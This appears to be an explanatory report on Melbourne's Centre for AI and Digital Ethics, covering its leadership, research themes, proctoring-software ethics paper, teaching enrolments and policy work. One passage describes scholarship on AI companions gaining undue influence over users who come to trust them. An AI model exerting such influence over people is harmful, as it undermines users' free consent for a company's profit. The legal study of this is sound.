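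The Centre's research themes also shifted towards law. In 2021 it had six research streams, none with "law" in its name. One was AI-assisted decision making, which was very close to Miller's speciality. By mid-2026 there were five themes, including "AI, Law and Legal Institutions", and no title mentioned decision making. Titles are weak evidence, since research on automated decisions could fit under several of the newer themes. The shift towards law had also begun before Miller left. He was one of the four leaders of the Ninian Stephen Law Program from 2021, and a large grant for research on lawyers would have moved the Centre towards law whoever was in charge.

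By contrast, most of CAIDE's students in 2024 took subjects in computing and information systems. Of the 712 students it counted that year, 450 took subjects that Coghlan led, 232 took Paterson's and 30 took Michael Wildenauer's. Both of Coghlan's subjects were in computing and information systems, and *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* alone had 400 students. Research leadership is more evenly split between engineering and law. Of the thirteen theme leaders in mid-2026, four were from engineering and three from law, or four if Ward counts as law school staff.

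The Centre has kept some expertise in Miller's field. Liz Sonenberg, who sits on the advisory board, gave a conference address on explainable AI in 2022 and another on agents and humans in 2024. But an adviser has less say than a co-director over what a centre works on. The computing school still provides many of CAIDE's people and most of its students, but it no longer has an equal share in directing the Centre.

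Paterson is also the only person to have led the Centre for its whole existence. Until 2024 it had no deputy who could replace her. Both present deputies are from the engineering faculty, so if either succeeded her, the Centre would have no lawyer among its leaders unless it appointed one.

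## What research, teaching and policy work has come of it?

Most of CAIDE's research is about AI that people already encounter as customers, patients, students, workers or parties to a court case. Its main subjects are fairness, privacy, consumer protection, health, education and law. The centre has done little research on whether highly capable AI could escape human control or cause a catastrophe, the central worry of many AI safety researchers.

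The Centre has had some contact with that field. It sent a research assistant, Mariam Nadeem, to the Australian AI Safety Forum in November 2024. A year later the Centre hosted an international conference on AI governance, and CAIDE's *AI, Society and the Digital Divide* lists Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about losing control of advanced AI, among the speakers. But the conference's theme, "Inclusive AI: Who Builds – Who Benefits", was much closer to the Centre's usual interests.

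### From six streams to five themes

CAIDE has regrouped its research twice. Its *End of Year Report* (2021) lists six research streams, its 2024 brochure lists five themes, and its mid-2026 staff page lists a different five. The table matches them approximately by subject.

| Subject | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | The Ethics of AI in Healthcare | AI, robots, health and human flourishing | AI, Health and Wellbeing |
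| Living with machines | AI in Private Spaces | AI, robots, health and human flourishing | The Ethics of Interacting with Machines |
| Education | EdTech | AI and learning | AI and the Future of Education |
| Law and regulation | No separate stream | AI and governance | AI, Law and Legal Institutions |
| Inequality | No separate stream | AI and the peripheries | AI, Society and the Digital Divide |
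| Automated decisions | AI-assisted decision making | No separate theme | No separate theme |
| Philosophy of AI | No separate stream | AI and the philosophers | No separate theme |

The other two streams in 2021 were about animals and art. According to CAIDE's *Research and Policy*, work on both continues outside the themes, alongside research on Indigenous languages.

In 2021 Coghlan led three of the six streams and Paterson led AI in Private Spaces, which had six projects. One was about the devices parents use to track their children, and another was about automated nursing observations in psychiatric wards. By 2026 leadership was more widely shared. Cheong and Shanton Chang, a professor of information systems, lead the digital divide theme, Coghlan and Flore lead the one on interacting with machines, and Paterson leads the law theme with three colleagues.

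As part of the Centre's theme on inequality, two of its doctoral students, Susie Sheldrick and Joshua Rose, studied small businesses in rural Australia, drawing on qualitative research there and in northern Sweden. They found that government support for AI in small firms was substantial but insufficient for remote ones. CAIDE reported that they were also concerned about firms' dependence on foreign-owned platforms.

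"AI and the philosophers", which covered what consciousness is and whether machines can be moral, has no obvious successor. Five of the seven items in Coghlan and Flore's theme, *The Ethics of Interacting with Machines*, are Paterson's legal work, although the theme might seem the natural place for such questions. CAIDE's legal work therefore extends well beyond the theme with "law" in its title.

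CAIDE's own pages differ on some details. *Research Themes* gives six themes for 2025 and 2026, while the staff page gives five. The staff page names Carlo Perrotta as co-leader of the education theme, while *AI and the Future of Education* names Iorio.

### Is exam supervision software ethical?

When COVID-19 closed campuses, many universities held exams in students' homes and used software to watch for cheating. In *Good Proctor or “Big Brother”?*, Coghlan, Miller and Paterson (2021) asked whether universities could justify this monitoring, and under what conditions. The paper is a good example of the Centre's joint research because a philosopher, a computer scientist and a lawyer wrote it together, and their own university also had to decide how to run exams.

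The software usually takes control of a student's camera and microphone. It may also check identity documents, block browser tabs and ask the student to pan the camera around the room. Many systems use a machine learning model trained on thousands of videos of ordinary behaviour and of behaviour that looks suspicious, such as repeatedly glancing away from the screen. The model flags anything similar to the suspicious behaviour, and a person decides how to interpret it.

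A flag is therefore evidence of unusual behaviour and not of cheating, since honest students also talk to themselves and look around while they think. The model will also make mistakes. Coghlan and colleagues gave 95% as an example of the accuracy a developer might accept. A system that wrongly flagged 5% of honest students would flag 50 out of every 1,000, and a lecturer would have to judge each case.

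The paper applies six principles from AI ethics: fairness, transparency, privacy, respect for autonomy, accountability and non-maleficence (not causing unjustified harm). It adds academic integrity, liberty and trust as wider values. Some of these support using the software, because cheating is unfair to honest students and can damage a university's culture, and exams at home can help parents, students with limited mobility and those who live far away.

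But it can also be unfair. Students without a reliable internet connection or a quiet room are at a disadvantage. Facial recognition in some systems reportedly had more trouble with darker skin, and a model of "normal" exam behaviour may flag students with disabilities who move or look around differently.

Coghlan and colleagues rejected one defence of the software on privacy grounds, that supervisors in exam halls also watch students closely and hardly anyone objects. They wrote that the comparison would be fair only if the supervisor sat near one student and stared at them throughout the exam. An online supervisor can also see into a student's bedroom, pause the recording and watch it again in private. In an exam hall, the presence of other people gives the student some protection.

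They were also sceptical about consent. A student who clicks "agree" has not really consented if refusing means missing the exam, so genuine consent would require letting students choose a human supervisor without penalty. They accepted that universities might find this unmanageable, and that a court in Amsterdam had found that students had no right to opt out. They did not think compulsion was always wrong, but they thought a university that compels students to use the software must protect their interests in other ways.

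The authors rejected a permissive approach but did not say whether universities should ban the software or restrict it to some situations. They instead offered six questions for universities to ask:

- Would another kind of assessment do?
- Could some or all students sit the exam in person?
- Would academic integrity really suffer too much without the software?
- Would informed students find it acceptable?
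- Does it fit the university's role in society?
- Could the university stop using it once conditions allow?

They also wanted universities to consult students beforehand, offer alternatives to those with serious objections, and provide appeals and audits afterwards. They argued that software companies could not escape responsibility by leaving all the choices to their customers.

The authors did not publish a list of who wrote what, so each field's contribution has to be inferred. Ethics provided the structure of the argument and the account of when compulsion is justified. Computing supplied the explanation of how developers train the models and why errors and bias are hard to remove. Law probably contributed most to the passages on consent, privacy legislation and the right to contest an accusation, where the authors cite Paterson's earlier work on consent. The right to contest depends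 on all three fields, because students would struggle to appeal against a flag that nobody can explain.

The paper is mostly philosophical, however, and contains little on what Australian law requires. The authors collected no data of their own and called for studies of whether the software deters cheating or only changes how people cheat. Elisa Shioji, one of the Centre's doctoral candidates, later wrote a related conference paper with five co-authors, including the computer scientist Shaanan Cohney, on how institutions decide whether to use such software. CAIDE lists the 2025 paper among its publications.

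Coghlan has also continued to work on surveillance in education. In 2025 he and three co-authors, led by his former doctoral student Bingyi Han, published a study of students' concerns about AI that works alongside teachers in university classrooms. According to CAIDE, Han's research draws on experiments and students' own accounts, so it supplies some of the evidence the 2021 paper lacked.

### AI companions and undue influence

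In 2026 Paterson and Elise Bant published "The Undue Influence of AI Assistants, Agents and Companions" in the *Journal of Equity*. According to CAIDE, they explore whether and how the law of undue influence can respond to dealings between consumers and AI services.

Under this doctrine, a court can set aside a gift or contract if one person's influence over another meant the decision was not freely made. Typical cases involve a solicitor and client, or a religious leader and follower. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to influence between people, but someone who talks to a chatbot every day may come to trust it just as much, and the company behind it may profit from what that person then buys.

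The doctrine seems promising here because courts look mainly at the quality of the weaker party's consent. They do not always need proof that the stronger party intended harm, and such intent would be hard to find in a program. A court would still have to decide when a chatbot's influence counts as the company's own.

### The Ninian Stephen Law Program

The Ninian Stephen Law Program examined whether Australian lawyers were ready to advise on new technology. It started from "systems thinking", an approach common in engineering that studies how people and the things they make affect each other. For lawyers, this means considering how an organisation actually uses a product as well as the legislation that covers it.

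Abedi, Miller and Ahmad (2025) report in *Legal, Ethical and Technological Challenges of New Emerging Technologies for Lawyers* that, for the main study, they interviewed 26 in-house lawyers, who work for a company or other organisation rather than a law firm, and then ran a broader survey. Interviews can reveal problems that researchers had not thought to ask about, and a survey can then measure how common those problems are.

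The University of Melbourne's *New Legal Thinking for Emerging Technologies* (2024), the full report of the study, describes lawyers as "currently ill-equipped to deal with the coming wave of emerging technology". Clients and employers were asking for more advice on technology, but lawyers lacked the skills to give it and seldom worked closely with technical specialists. CAIDE also blamed outdated ideas of what lawyers do and the way organisations were structured. Abedi and colleagues found that lawyers faced complicated legislation and unclear regulation. The report recommended continual training, more attention to ethics and closer work with other professions.

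The participants were technology lawyers, who probably knew more about the subject than most of their colleagues, so the profession as a whole may have been even less prepared. But in-house lawyers do different work from barristers and judges, and interviews and surveys do not test the quality of legal advice.

The Menzies Leadership Foundation's *Stories of leadership* (2024) announced the report on 25 November. CAIDE had already released it in March, so this was probably a second round of publicity.

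The Centre responded to the findings with five policy forums between August and November 2024. For each, it prepared a discussion paper, brought together experts from fields such as law, economics and technology, and afterwards produced a policy paper. The forums followed the Chatham House rule, so participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. According to CAIDE, the subjects were copyright and the creative industries, legal education, competition, fake content in election campaigns, and fraud.

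Only the forum on legal education dealt directly with lawyers' training. The others were about what the law should be, which helps policymakers more than an in-house lawyer who doesn't understand a product. The "LawTech Snapshots" that CAIDE has released since early 2025 are closer to that lawyer's needs. They summarise how the legal sector uses generative AI and which policies apply, and Melbourne Law School says they include guidance from courts and regulators in Australia and overseas.

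### Viet Nam and India

For the Viet Nam project, CAIDE worked with the country's Ministry of Justice and universities in Hanoi. In June 2024, it hosted a ministry delegation in Melbourne. Over three days, the visitors covered generative AI and data protection, Singapore's methods for checking AI systems, EU law, deepfakes, and Australian online safety law. At the ministry's request, they also met lawyers from two large firms who described how they used AI at work.

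The delegates were especially interested in the "AI value chain", which sets out who develops, deploys and uses a system. CAIDE explained that this helps a government see where it could regulate. For instance, a country that imports most of its AI may find it easier to make rules for the businesses that deploy a system than for the foreign company that built it.

Ten delegates with backgrounds in health care, AI and inclusion visited Melbourne, Sydney and Canberra in October 2024 for the India project, and their discussions helped the team develop policy recommendations. Melbourne Law School says that the Viet Nam project "strengthened the capacity" of lawyers there, but gives no before-and-after measure of their knowledge or advice. The published evidence for both projects mainly covers who met and what they discussed.

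### Teaching

CAIDE's clearest growth has been in teaching. Its first subject, AI, Ethics and the Law, had 168 students in 2020. It is a breadth subject, which undergraduates take outside their main field. The first class came from science, arts and biomedicine. The figures in the table are from CAIDE's annual reports for 2020, 2021 and 2024.

| Subject | 2020 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, Ethics and the Law | 168 | 136 | 184 |
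| The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence | Not yet offered | 169 | 400 |
| New Technology Law | Not listed | 35 | 28 |
| AI and Consumer Protection Law, later Regulating AI | Not listed | 28 | 20 |
| Other subjects | Not stated | None listed | 80 |
| Centre's total | Not stated | 377 | 712 |

Enrolments in the four subjects listed for 2021 add up to 368, nine fewer than the total, and CAIDE did not explain the difference. The 2024 figures do add up. The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a subject for computing students, accounts for more than two-thirds of the growth between the two years (231 of 335 students). Enrolments fell in both law subjects in the table.

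These totals probably count enrolments, so someone who took two subjects would appear twice. The 2024 total also includes 50 students in Emerging Technologies and Issues, a general information systems subject. But the total seems to leave out some people the Centre taught, because it includes 15 students for a short professional course on AI ethics, while an appendix to the same report also mentions two groups of 40 from the Department of Home Affairs.

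CAIDE now also trains people who will teach others. It has worked with AVPN, a network of social investors, to run workshops for charities in Australia and New Zealand and to help develop lesson plans and an online course about AI for schoolteachers.

### Submissions and advice to government

The Centre's best-documented policy work is its submission to the federal review of the Privacy Act, Australia's main privacy law. Lodders led the submission, and Leins, Paterson and others contributed. It covered consent, automated decisions and enforcement. According to CAIDE, the Attorney-General's 2021 discussion paper quoted the submission three times and cited it 37 times.

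If that count is right, officials read the submission closely and found it useful on many points. They didn't necessarily agree with it, since discussion papers also cite submissions to record disagreement.

The Government replied to the finished review in September 2023. It agreed to 38 of the 116 proposals, agreed in principle to 68 and only noted the other ten. Parliament passed the first changes in late 2024, including a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. From 10 December 2026, organisations must also disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people.

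Those changes left out a proposal the Government had accepted in principle, that organisations should handle personal information only in ways that are "fair and reasonable". The proposal resembles the "reasonable expectation" test the University wanted in 2019. The reforms address some of the subjects the Centre works on, but many other groups took part in the review, so it is not possible to say what difference the Centre made.

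Paterson had a more direct role in 2024 as a member of the federal Government's temporary AI expert group, which advised on safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. In September that year, after the group's term had ended, the Government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for such uses, but its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead. Membership of the group shows that ministers valued Paterson's expertise, but the group gave its advice collectively.

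Other members of the Centre have advised public bodies. In 2024 Cheong gave evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into technology at work, and Michael Wildenauer joined an Australian Human Rights Commission expert group on neurotechnology. Paterson trained Treasury staff in consumer law and, with two colleagues, spoke to the judges of Victoria's County Court about AI.

CAIDE counted three policy submissions in 2020 and four in 2021, but it probably counted one twice, which would make the total six. Both lists include a Lodders-led submission to the Privacy Act review, and the Centre described the one in the 2021 list as its first.

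### Counting publications

For 2020, CAIDE gave a headline figure of 11 peer-reviewed publications but listed 14. One article on COVID-19 tracing, in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, appears three times with the same identification number, twice under Coghlan, Cheong and Ben Coghlan and once under Leins and two different co-authors. Counting that article once leaves 12 publications, one more than the headline figure.

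The Centre counted 26 items for 2024, but its list includes conference talks, prizes and work not yet published, so readers cannot tell which 26 it counted. The list combines work by the Centre's staff, affiliates and students, including cryptography papers that Cohney, an affiliate in the computing school, would probably have written without CAIDE.

CAIDE listed 60 media interviews for 2024, which suggests that journalists know to contact the centre. However, it listed several of them twice, including Paterson's comments on the CrowdStrike computer outage, and others were about the price of bitcoin or Taylor Swift tickets. Event registrations fell from more than 3,000 in 2021 to 864 in 2024, perhaps because online events had been easier to join during the lockdowns. Newsletter subscribers rose from 1,708 to 2,500 over the same period.
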